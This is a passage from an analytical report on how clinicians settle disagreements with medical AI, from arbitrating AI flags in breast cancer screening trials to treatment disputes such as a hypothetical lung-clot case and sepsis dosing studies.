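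The same row roughly indicates how much arbitration varies from one pair to the next. The centres had recalled all 352 of these women, but the study's readers, looking at the same mammograms years later, would have dismissed 26 in the human arm, where no AI was involved. The same variation presumably explains some of the dismissals in the AI arm.

It's also uncertain how many of the later cancers anyone could have diagnosed earlier. Some next-round cancers may not have existed at the time of the original mammogram, and further tests after a recall might have found nothing. The study counts every recall of a woman who later had cancer as a success, so it probably overstates both how much early detection the AI offered and how much of it was lost through arbitration.

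### Why arbitrators overruled correct warnings

The pairs overruled the AI in 93 women who had or later developed cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers; another 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The pairs also correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 women without cancer, or about 25 for every cancer they dismissed.

In many of the 93 cases, the AI correctly flagged the woman but marked the wrong place. Warren and colleagues could check the location in 84 cases. In 36 of these, the AI had not marked the cancer. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, and in 20 it had marked both the cancer and harmless areas. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one but missed another.

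An arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious at a marked spot in one of those 36 women was right about that spot. The AI's lead in early detection was therefore smaller than it looked. It flagged 27% of women with interval cancers and 29% of those with next-round cancers, but marked the actual cancer in only 16% and 15% respectively. A wrong mark can still help if it is in the correct breast, because a radiologist doing further tests on that breast may find a cancer a few centimetres away. At the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the AI marked the correct breast for 88% of the interval cancers it flagged, but the exact spot for only 58%.

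Wrong marks can't account for the 48 women in whom the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly, but earlier mammograms may explain some of these cases. Arbitrators could compare the new images with the old ones, which the AI didn't use, and a spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless. Of the 93 women, 75% had earlier images, compared with 51% of all women arbitrated in the AI arm. Readers said the earlier images had changed their decision in about two thirds of the cases where they existed. But some slow-growing cancers would also look much the same after three years, so this rule of thumb would fail for those women.

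The gap between 75% and 51% is weaker evidence than it seems. Women attending for the first time have no earlier images, and readers recall them far more often anyway. They therefore make up a large share of arbitrations but a smaller share of the women arbitrators dismiss, whether or not anyone compares old and new images.

Low trust is another possible explanation. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before the study. Afterwards, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options, and only one chose anything above "moderately". Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcium deposits, and twelve that it was unreliable when earlier images existed. The pairs were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. But people who have just decided a warning is wrong will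 naturally say they are dissatisfied with it, so this figure doesn't show whether distrust caused the decision.

The pairs of readers reviewed 3,124 women without cancer whom the AI had flagged for recall, and they recalled 817. Not all of these recalls can be attributed to the AI, because at the centre that arbitrates all recalls, the first reader had also flagged some of the women. Still, readers who ignored the AI would have recalled fewer of them.

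The rarity of cancer probably mattered as well. Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 8,148 involved women without cancer, so a pair working through a batch of ten would often see no cancer. Readers seem to adjust to how common cancer is, since the radiologists in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues were quicker to suspect it when half the women in a set had it. Arbitrators who expect most warnings to be false will demand stronger evidence than early cancers usually show.

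The best-supported explanation is the wrong marks, which account for about two fifths of the cases that Warren and colleagues could check. The study can't separate the other explanations, because an arbitrator could have several reasons to dismiss the same cancer: it was faint, it looked unchanged since the last screening, and unfamiliar software had flagged it among hundreds of false alarms. An experiment could isolate the effect of distrust in the software by showing all arbitrators the same marks and telling half of the arbitrators that a colleague had drawn them.

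The AI warnings that the pairs overruled still indicated a higher risk of later cancer. Among women with no cancer found at the original screening, about 3.4% of those with overruled warnings had an interval or next-round cancer, compared with 0.8% overall. A screening programme could invite the women with overruled warnings back sooner than three years or offer them an ultrasound. Warren and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not test them.

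### How much work arbitration takes

Replacing the second reader with AI halves the number of human readings before arbitration but creates more disputes. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the share of women whose cases went to arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. At the other centre, where arbitrators already reviewed every case that either reader flagged, it rose from 11.3% to 13.8%.

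Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time fell by 40% overall, on the assumption that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives a somewhat smaller saving:

| | Human arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Single readings | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Total, with each arbitration counted as five readings | 108,449 | 72,017 |

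That is a reduction of about 34%. Kelly and colleagues made the same assumption for their five services and calculated a 32% reduction, after including the women whose mammograms the AI couldn't process and who still needed two human readers. A reduction of about a third therefore seems more realistic than 40%.

The conclusion that AI saves time holds even if an arbitration takes much longer than a reading. The AI arm needed 45,602 fewer readings and 1,834 more arbitrations, so an arbitration would have to take as long as 25 readings before the saving disappeared. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, it would have to take as long as 18.

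However, a service can have too few arbitrators for its disputed cases even when its total reading time falls. Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. If such a service uses an AI for the second reading, it frees the radiographers' time but gives its arbitrators about 50% more work.

The extra work also depends on the AI's operating point, which can be wrong from the first day. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI in the background at two services in 2023, with an operating point based on older mammograms. In roughly the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to choose a stricter setting, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. Nobody acted on these flags, but in a working programme most of them would have gone to arbitrators, who might have grown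 tired and learned to dismiss them.

### Keeping both readers and adding the AI

Three European programmes kept two human readers for every mammogram and used AI as an extra check. When the AI suspected cancer and the readers had not asked for a recall, the programmes sent the mammogram for further human review. Unlike those in the London study, these reviews led to real recalls and biopsies.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a project that ran in the Aberdeen area of Scotland from February to October 2023. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a rollout at four Hungarian sites that began with pilots in 2021 and became routine in July 2022. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer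 screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) covers six sites of one screening unit in Germany.

| | Women | Sent on because of the AI | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalls per 100 sent on | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland (GEMINI) | 10,889 | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 4 | 20 |
| Hungary | 25,065 | 2,210 | 70 | 24 | 3 | 34 |
| Germany | 15,356 | about 861 | 149 | 10 | 17 | 7 |

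Arbitrators in all the programmes reviewed a similar number of extra cases for each extra cancer found, between 86 and 122, but the number of unnecessary recalls differed more. For roughly the same number of extra cancers, the German programme recalled 139 women without cancer and the Scottish one recalled 44.

Different rules for review probably explain part of this. In Scotland and Hungary, a case qualified for review only if the final decision after double reading was not to recall the woman, including cases that one reader had flagged and an arbitrator had dismissed. Senior readers then reviewed these cases separately, with the AI's marks visible. In Germany, the AI acted as a third reader before any final decision. Its cases went to the ordinary consensus meeting, where two readers and a programme director discussed them alongside the cases that humans had flagged. The 861 German cases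 are those that neither human reader had flagged, calculated by subtracting the cases that humans alone would have sent to the meeting.

The German AI also flagged more selectively, adding 5.6% of women to the review list, compared with 12.4% in Scotland and 8.8% in Hungary. Stronger warnings on average could explain a higher share of recalls, but we would then also expect a larger share of the recalled women to have cancer, and a smaller share did. A meeting convened to discuss suspicious mammograms may be more inclined to recall than a senior reader working through a list of women whom colleagues have already cleared, but the programmes differ in too many other ways to be sure.

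In the larger pilot of the Hungarian rollout, three radiologists each reviewed all 1,024 flagged cases, and one of them decided after considering all three opinions. They recalled 22 women, of whom 13 had cancer. In routine use, a single radiologist decided each of 1,186 cases. Those radiologists recalled 48 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Three opinions may have filtered out false alarms, but Ng and colleagues also changed the AI's operating point between the two phases, and the numbers are small. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, which made the AI.

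Stricter settings would have saved the arbitrators a lot of work while missing few of the extra cancers. In routine use in Hungary, a higher threshold would have cut the reviews from 1,186 to 457 and still flagged ten of the 11 extra cancers. In Scotland, it would have cut them from 1,345 to 896 and also kept ten of 11. Finding the last cancer therefore took 729 more reviews in Hungary and 449 more in Scotland. Programmes with plenty of senior readers might well accept that extra work, while others would do better to use the time elsewhere.

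### Thirty seconds per case

Unusually, a member of the GEMINI team timed the reviews with a stopwatch. Reviewers settled 848 of the 1,345 cases (63%) within 30 seconds and about 90% within a minute. They recalled 0.8% of the women whose cases took up to 30 seconds. The recall rate rose to 5.3% for reviews of 30 to 60 seconds, 16.7% for one to two minutes and 31.3% for longer ones.

Reviewers probably dismissed obvious false alarms quickly and spent longer on mammograms that worried them, so more time would not necessarily have led to more recalls. Three of the 11 cancers were found in reviews of 30 seconds or less, so a quick look was sometimes enough to recognise a cancer once the AI had pointed to it.

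The reviewers gave a reason for each dismissal. In 54% of cases, the area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram. In another 30%, the AI had marked something with benign features, and in 7% it had marked calcium in a blood vessel. Over half of the dismissals therefore relied on earlier images that the AI had not used. Software that could compare old and new mammograms might spare arbitrators many of these cases, but it might also share their tendency to miss cancers that change slowly.

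Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,290 dismissed women had cancer. De Vries and colleagues don't have the three years of follow-up that would show this, and neither do the Hungarian and German studies. The London results suggest that some of the women did have cancer.

The 11 cancers also can't all count as discoveries by the AI. Four of the women had already been through arbitration after the routine readings, so at least one human reader had suspected something and an arbitrator had dismissed it. The AI's warning led two or three senior readers to review these women's images again, with instructions to recall women with even subtle changes. Perhaps a similar panel would have recalled some of them without any AI. Testing that would have required sending the panel a sample of cases that the AI had not flagged.

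The AI's contribution is clearer in the other seven cases, because routine reading had ended without a dispute. If only disagreement between human readers triggered a human second opinion, these cases would never have received one.

### Whether it matters who raised the alarm

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD provides the most direct evidence that arbitrators treat AI warnings differently from colleagues' warnings. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women in Stockholm between April 2021 and June 2022. If any of the three flagged a case, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports how these discussions ended. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

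| Who flagged the case | Recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The AI | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| The AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Radiologists recalled women about three times as often when only one colleague had flagged them as when only the AI had. But the women recalled after only the AI flagged them were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Despite fewer recalls, flags from the AI alone led to the detection of twice as many cancers as flags from one radiologist alone.

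The radiologists plausibly demanded stronger evidence from the AI than from each other, and would have found more cancers by applying the same standard to both, but the 22% figure isn't enough to show this. It is an average for the few AI cases that looked suspicious enough to recall, and the next most suspicious cases might have contained far fewer cancers. The researchers also accept that radiologists may have dismissed the AI's cases because the signs were harder for a human to see, rather than because they distrusted the software. Follow-up for interval cancers should show how many of the dismissed women had cancer.

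When two radiologists agreed that a mammogram was suspicious and the AI did not, only 2.5% of the women they recalled had cancer. Two radiologists can evidently raise the same false alarm, just as they can miss the same cancer. Karin Dembrower, who led the research, says in a statement from Capio S:t Göran hospital that radiologists tend to agree with each other because they see the same things.

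That statement also says that involving AI increased the share of cancers detected almost tenfold. The figure seems to come from comparing the 25% in the fourth row with the 2.5% in the second. Those are the percentages of recalled women who had cancer, so recalls involving the AI were much better targeted, but the percentages don't show that the hospital found ten times as many cancers.

The hospital has since made AI part of every reading. It reports recalling slightly fewer women than before and finding slightly more cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* adds that readers and AI together flagged more examinations after the change, so the discussions must have dismissed a larger share of those flagged. This before-and-after comparison can reflect changes in the women screened or the staff, but it fits the London finding that arbitrators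 can dismiss enough of an AI's extra false alarms to avoid recalling more women.

### A trial that will measure arbitration

EDITH, a randomised trial in England, should give firmer answers. It began on 23 November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), so it has no results yet.

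The trial's entry in the ISRCTN public registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms. In the first, two people read each mammogram as usual. In the second, the AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the AI reads first and determines whether one or two people then read the mammogram, knowing what it found. In both AI arms, human arbitrators review disagreements about recall and every case with a very high AI score, even if nobody disagrees. The rule about high scores would catch some cases in which a reader would have disagreed but was swayed by seeing the AI's result.

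The researchers will count arbitrations, cancers and recalls, and measure workload. They regard finding one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a worthwhile improvement. The extra reviews in Scotland and Hungary achieved about that much, while the difference in the London study was about a fifth of that. The main analysis will come at the end of the trial, before the interval cancers are known. The later follow-up will matter more for learning how many correct warnings arbitrators dismiss.

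### Beyond screening

The recall rates in these studies are a poor guide to what second clinicians would or should do in other parts of medicine. In the screening example at the start of this report, only 8 of the AI's 107 warnings were correct. Among 1,000 emergency patients, 300 of whom have a fracture, an AI with the same sensitivity and specificity would give 310 warnings, of which 240 would be correct. An emergency radiologist who dismissed more than nine in ten warnings, as screening arbitrators tend to, would miss many fractures.

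Clinicians are not always reluctant to believe AI. The ScreenTrustCAD researchers speculate that radiologists in any setting might underestimate its accuracy, but in the study of ear diseases, clinicians usually gave up their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed. Disease was common in the images they saw, the AI was usually right when it disagreed with them, and they were reconsidering their own answers rather than judging a dispute between others. Any of these differences could explain why they behaved so differently from the screening arbitrators.

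A screening arbitrator's task is also unusually simple. The arbitrator chooses between further tests and a routine invitation in a few years' time, and the decision can wait a week for a meeting. A pathologist reviewing a disputed biopsy may have to make a diagnosis that determines whether the patient has surgery. A second doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient and ask about symptoms, which provides more information than a set of images, but may have only minutes to decide. Half-minute reviews like GEMINI's would be too short for a dispute that depends on months of medical history.

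The London study's method applies to other areas of medicine better than its numbers do. The study compared the AI's findings before human review with those that remained afterwards, checked whether the AI had marked the right place, and followed up patients whose AI warnings reviewers had dismissed. A hospital that sends disputed fractures or biopsies to a second clinician could do the same. If it didn't follow up those patients, it would see the false alarms its second clinicians had dismissed but miss the correct warnings they had also dismissed.

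## Disagreements that another clinician cannot settle

Follow-up can show whether arbitrators were right to dismiss a mammogram, because the woman either had cancer or didn't. But many disputes are about how to treat a patient, and in those it may never become clear who was right.

Pozzi and colleagues build their paper around a hypothetical dispute of this kind. A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient also has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, which stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. The physician, Dr Parker, would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. PE-TER has performed about as well as clinicians over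 five years of routine use, so neither the system nor the physician has an obviously better record.

They agree that the clot is there but disagree about the treatment, and clinical guidelines don't resolve the disagreement. As many as 30% of patients with untreated lung clots die. But some studies suggest that small clots don't always need treatment, especially in people who bleed easily, though the evidence is mixed.

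### What the dispute is about

Some made-up numbers help separate the possible reasons for the dispute. Suppose 3% of patients like this one would have another serious clot over the next three months if doctors only monitored them, and 1% would if they took blood thinners. Suppose also that blood thinners would cause serious bleeding in an extra 4%. Treating 100 such patients would then prevent two serious clots and cause four serious bleeds, so treatment is better only if a serious clot is more than twice as bad as a serious bleed. The dispute between Dr Parker and PE-TER could be about the risks themselves, which risks are acceptable, or how bad each outcome would be for this patient.

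Dr Parker and PE-TER could differ over the risks because they have different evidence. Dr Parker has met the patient, who looks stable and is worried about blood thinners after a bad experience with them. PE-TER may have little beyond the scan. Pozzi and colleagues imagine it comparing the patient with others who are stable and otherwise healthy, which is a strange comparison for someone with kidney disease and past bleeding. If PE-TER wasn't given the medical history, somebody should enter it and run the program again. A second clinician who examines the patient and reads the records might notice something Dr Parker missed, but one who receives only the scan would be missing the same information as the AI.

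Sometimes the AI uses more evidence than the clinicians do. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), an AI agent assessed how urgently patients monitored at home needed attention, and it rated 105 cases as more urgent than the majority of clinicians had. In 20 of them, it had responded to several days of worsening readings. In another 15, it had accounted for the patient already receiving extra oxygen, which makes a low oxygen level more worrying. Two physicians independently reviewed the 17 widest disagreements and supported the AI's higher rating in 88% to 94% of them. This doesn't prove the patients were in danger, but it suggests that a second clinician can help with this kind of dispute. The second clinician has to look at the past week's readings, because someone who checks only today's will probably repeat the first clinician's answer.

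People can also weigh the same evidence differently. Dr Parker and PE-TER might both take the past bleeding into account but disagree about how much it raises the risk now. A specialist in blood clotting may know the research better than Dr Parker and could correct her if she is badly wrong, but specialists also disagree with each other. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI's warnings were meaningful. New results may help more than another opinion. An ultrasound of the legs, where many lung clots start, could reveal another clot, and a repeat blood test could show whether the patient's kidneys are getting worse.

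Even if Dr Parker's numbers all matched PE-TER's, the two could still apply different limits on acceptable risk. With the numbers above, a doctor who won't accept more than a 2% risk of a serious clot would prescribe blood thinners, while one who won't accept more than a 3% risk of causing a serious bleed would not. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both recommendations are cautious, since one guards against clots and the other against bleeding. A second clinician could tell Dr Parker that her limits are unusual, which would be useful if a recent patient's death from bleeding had shaken her. But the second clinician's limits may not be right for this patient either.

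Finally, the dispute may depend on the patient's values. The patient may fear another bleed more than a clot, or care most about getting home. Dr Parker can find this out only by talking to them. A second clinician could still make that conversation fairer, because Dr Parker has already taken a side and may describe the dangers of bleeding more vividly than those of a clot.

Disputes often have more than one of these sources. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the stomach. The physician suspects the stomach and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI reports a high probability of a heart problem and advises immediate admission. Blood tests for heart damage, repeated a few hours apart, would probably resolve much of this dispute. Whether the patient should stay in hospital in the meantime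 also depends on how much risk they will accept and whether a bed is free.

A clinician who asks for a second opinion should therefore say what the dispute is about. A radiologist can say whether there is a clot, and a clotting specialist can estimate the risk of bleeding, but neither can say which of those dangers the patient would rather face.

### Delay and a third answer

Pozzi and colleagues object to the delay because treatment for a lung clot works only if doctors give it promptly. This objection doesn't fit their own example well, since Dr Parker proposes not to treat the clot at all. If an hour's delay were dangerous, her plan would be far more dangerous. If her plan is reasonable because the clot is small and the patient is stable, there is probably time to phone a colleague.

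The objection that second opinions cause delay is much stronger when a patient has a large clot and falling blood pressure. The first clinician then has to act at once, though a colleague can review the decision soon afterwards. In breast screening, a few days' wait makes almost no difference. Delay is therefore a good reason not to require second opinions in emergencies, but not to abandon them elsewhere.

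The harm from waiting also depends on how the patient is treated in the meantime. A doctor could start with a treatment that is easy to stop, such as an intravenous blood thinner that wears off within hours. Even that might be too risky for someone who has bled before, so a hospital can't use the same interim treatment for everyone.

Pozzi and colleagues give thrombolysis, which uses drugs to dissolve a clot, as an example of a third answer that would complicate matters. But they say that doctors use it only in exceptional cases, so it would be a surprising choice for a stable patient with a small clot and a history of bleeding. A short course of blood thinners, which they suggest as a compromise, is a more likely third answer.

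A third answer can be useful because it suggests the case is uncertain. Suppose half of all treatment disputes are close calls, and a second clinician gives a third answer in 30% of the close calls and 5% of the others. A third answer would then raise the chance that the case is a close call from 50% to about 86%. Dr Parker would have more reason to choose a plan she can reverse, and to tell the patient that good doctors might disagree. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend that clinicians working with teams of AI agents treat unresolved conflicts between the agents as a sign of uncertainty rather than smooth them into a consensus.

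But someone still has to choose a treatment. If Dr Parker already knew the case was a close call, she would learn little from a third answer. The middle option isn't always the safest either, because a short course of blood thinners could cause a bleed and still fail to prevent another clot.

### When there is nobody to ask

Kempt and Nagel worry that AI that always needs a doctor alongside it could widen the gap between communities with plenty of doctors and those with none. They don't apply their rule of disagreement where there are no doctors.

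This exception doesn't cover a clinic with one doctor, an AI and no colleague to consult. A doctor working alone at night in a small hospital could phone a specialist elsewhere or transfer the patient, but sometimes neither is possible. The doctor then has to decide alone, and a rule that only requires consulting another physician gives no guidance on how.

### Why nobody may ever know who was right

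For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a hospital can count how often a second clinician is right in disputes and compare that with the AI's record, but it can't do this for Dr Parker's dispute over whether to monitor a patient or prescribe blood thinners. If she monitors the patient and they recover, they might also have recovered on blood thinners. If the patient takes blood thinners and bleeds, treatment may still have been the better choice, given what everyone knew at the time.

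Counting how many doctors agree doesn't show who is right. *Position* (2026), which criticises medical AI research for neglecting real treatment outcomes, illustrates this with 5,105 yes-or-no judgements that the language model GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each made. All three agreed on 66.2% of them. Even if all those shared answers were correct, the pattern of agreement would fit very different levels of accuracy. If the model were wrong about all the rest, it would be 66.2% accurate and the clinicians about 88%. If it were right about all the rest, it would be 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%.

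Intensive care doctors face this problem when they treat sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They can raise a patient's blood pressure with fluids or drugs called vasopressors. But excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, explain that some strategies lead to fewer deaths on average, but a doctor can't necessarily tell at the time which decision is better.

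*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) tested clinicians' reactions to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends sepsis treatments. The system sorts patients into 750 groups by measurements such as vital signs and blood results, and estimates which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses would best reduce deaths in each group. Researchers can't observe what would have happened if doctors had followed its recommendations, so they estimate this from past patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors happened to treat them much as the AI would have. The estimate could be badly wrong if there were few such patients, or if they were less ill than the others. The system also often rated several treatments about equally, so a doctor who rejected its top recommendation might have picked one it rated almost as highly.

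In the study, researchers asked 24 intensive care clinicians to choose treatments for four patients from past records. They had picked patients for whom the AI's advice differed from what doctors most often did in such cases. There were no correct answers to score against, so the researchers compared the clinicians' choices with the AI's advice, the treatment the real patient had received, and the majority choice of senior doctors who hadn't seen the AI's advice. These comparisons measure how far the clinicians agreed with the AI or with other doctors, so they can't show whether a second clinician would have improved the decision.

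A second clinician can still catch dangerous advice when nobody knows the best treatment. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 doctors each treat six sepsis cases in a simulated ward with a mannequin. Before seeing any AI advice, the doctors prescribed widely varying doses from the same information. The researchers then showed them invented AI advice, including some unsafe doses that were extremely high or low. If the AI's doses were about to be given automatically, the doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones.

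Festor and colleagues raise the figure from 83% to 92% by including doctors who would have let the unsafe dose go ahead but asked for a senior opinion. They assume the senior doctor would most likely have rejected the dose. That is plausible for an extreme dose, but no senior doctor gave an opinion, so the higher figure isn't evidence that second opinions work.

The first clinician may also pay less attention to a dose from a colleague than to one from an AI. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed 86 intensive care doctors either an AI's suggested doses or the doses that other doctors had prescribed. The AI's suggestions significantly changed their prescriptions, while the other doctors' doses did not. The comparison is not quite fair, because the other doctors' doses were real and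 differed in size from the AI's suggestions.

Disagreement with an AI may help even without a second clinician. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that across 6,928 sepsis patients, an AI's recommendations were better than doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 US critical care physicians six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, although always following the AI would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9% of the time. The researchers think the weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider the case.

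All the physicians received some form of AI advice, so the experiment can't show how well they would have done without it. The optimal treatment is also uncertain, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared on a treatment they didn't receive.

### Asking the same clinician to look again

Some German screening sites have used software that asks radiologists to reconsider their own readings when an AI disagrees. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the software. Those who did began by judging the mammogram without seeing the AI's marks. If they called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" marked the suspicious area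 and asked them to review their decision.

At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women, and the safety net warning appeared in 2,233 of their examinations. Radiologists accepted the warning in 1,077 (48%). After the usual consensus conference, the accepted warnings led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 examinations with a warning. The yield was high partly because the developers had set the AI to warn about only the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms.

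Eisemann and colleagues say that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. A more informative comparison is with ordinary double reading. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when using it. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000, so many of them could have been missed without the software. But the true difference between the groups could plausibly be between 0.3 and 1.7 per 1,000. The estimate also depends on the adjustment being right, because radiologists chose when to use the software and some favoured it for mammograms that the AI had already tagged as normal.

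Of the 204 cancers, 61 were still confined to the milk ducts, and some of those might never have caused harm.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings. A woman's case then reached the consensus conference only if the other radiologist had separately flagged her. Eisemann and colleagues will need two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of these women had cancer.

The safety net therefore doesn't replace a second clinician. It roughly halves the number of disputes that colleagues have to consider, but the radiologist whose judgement is in question decides which ones to drop. It takes little time, with a median reading time of 99 seconds for examinations with a warning. A doctor with nobody to ask could use something similar, though it would probably help less with a dispute like Dr Parker's, because she hasn't overlooked a spot that software could show her.

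### More tests, close follow-up or the patient's choice

Further tests are often the best response to a dispute about a diagnosis. The women recalled in PRAIM could have an ultrasound, additional X-ray views, an MRI scan or a biopsy. These tests found cancer in 204 of the 541 women recalled because of the safety net. The other 337 had the worry and inconvenience of a recall but were not diagnosed with cancer.

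Doctors don't always look for more evidence on their own. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors in their simulation. After unsafe advice, the doctors looked at the AI's screen more than after safe advice, but they didn't look more at the patient's chart or monitor. A hospital could prompt doctors to recheck both before they settle a dispute. New tests are worthwhile only if they could change the decision. The leg ultrasound would not help Dr Parker decide if she would monitor the patient whatever it showed.

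Close follow-up lets a clinician try one plan and change it if it isn't working. As one clinician says in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, "response to treatment is diagnostic information". A doctor can give a sepsis patient some fluid, see whether their blood pressure rises, and then decide whether to give more.

Dr Parker's plan also relies on close follow-up, which will work only if warning signs appear before serious harm. She can still start blood thinners if the patient slowly becomes more breathless, but a sudden large clot might kill the patient first. Dr Parker should decide in advance what would change her mind and who will check for it. Because the evidence on small clots is mixed, it is uncertain whether monitoring is as safe as treatment.

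Letting the patient decide makes most sense when the dispute is about values or which risks are acceptable. Using the made-up numbers, Dr Parker could explain that treating 100 similar people would prevent two serious clots and cause four serious bleeds. She should add that she and the AI disagree. Pozzi and Jongsma note that agreement between experts probably increases patients' trust, so hearing about the dispute could worry them. But hiding it would deny them a say in a decision that may depend on their preferences.

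The surveys in Munich and Tanta found that about three in ten medical students wanted the patient to choose when a physician and an AI disagreed. They did not measure whether patients who make these decisions end up healthier or happier with their care. A frightened patient who is struggling to breathe may not want to choose. And asking the patient can't settle a factual question, such as whether a mark on a scan is a clot.

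### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

Pozzi and colleagues are right that one standard protocol can't suit every type of dispute. If resolving a dispute depends on what the patient fears most, for instance, sending the scan to another radiologist won't help.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* distinguishes two kinds of disagreement among clinicians who rate notes written by AI. Disagreement about whether a note preserves an emergency instruction indicates an error that someone should resolve. But clinicians can reasonably disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and that disagreement is worth recording. The paper recommends choosing the method for resolving disagreements in advance. Hospitals could also choose in advance how to handle disputes about patients, with one procedure for factual questions and another for questions of risk and values.

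Without fixed rules, a patient's chance of getting a second opinion can depend on which doctor is on duty. In Festor's simulation, junior doctors asked for one in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Some of this difference makes sense because junior doctors know less. Doctors used their discretion fairly well. They asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing the AI's advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice, and many of those who didn't ask would have stopped the unsafe dose anyway. But a senior doctor who is confidently wrong is unlikely to ask, and a fixed rule would catch some of those mistakes.

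Rules also make decisions easier to audit. If a hospital requires a second opinion whenever the doctor's dose and the AI's differ by more than a set amount, it can count how often doctors skip it. If doctors refer only the cases they find difficult, those patients will probably do worse than others, and second opinions may look harmful when they aren't. The hospital could instead randomly choose which non-urgent disputes get a second opinion, then compare deaths and complications in the two groups. This would show whether second opinions help on average, even though nobody knows who was right about each patient.

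Rules can also take a colleague away from a patient with greater need, or delay treatment in an emergency that nobody foresaw. Clinicians therefore need to be able to depart from a rule if they record why. If many do so for the same reason, the hospital should change the rule.

It is safer for a hospital to set rules for handling the disagreement than to dictate the treatment. It could require Dr Parker to check what information PE-TER received, consult a clotting specialist if the patient is stable, and ask the patient which risk they would rather take. It could also specify how long she may wait for an answer and who decides if the specialist suggests something else. She would still have to use her judgement about the blood thinners, but the hospital could see how she reached her decision.
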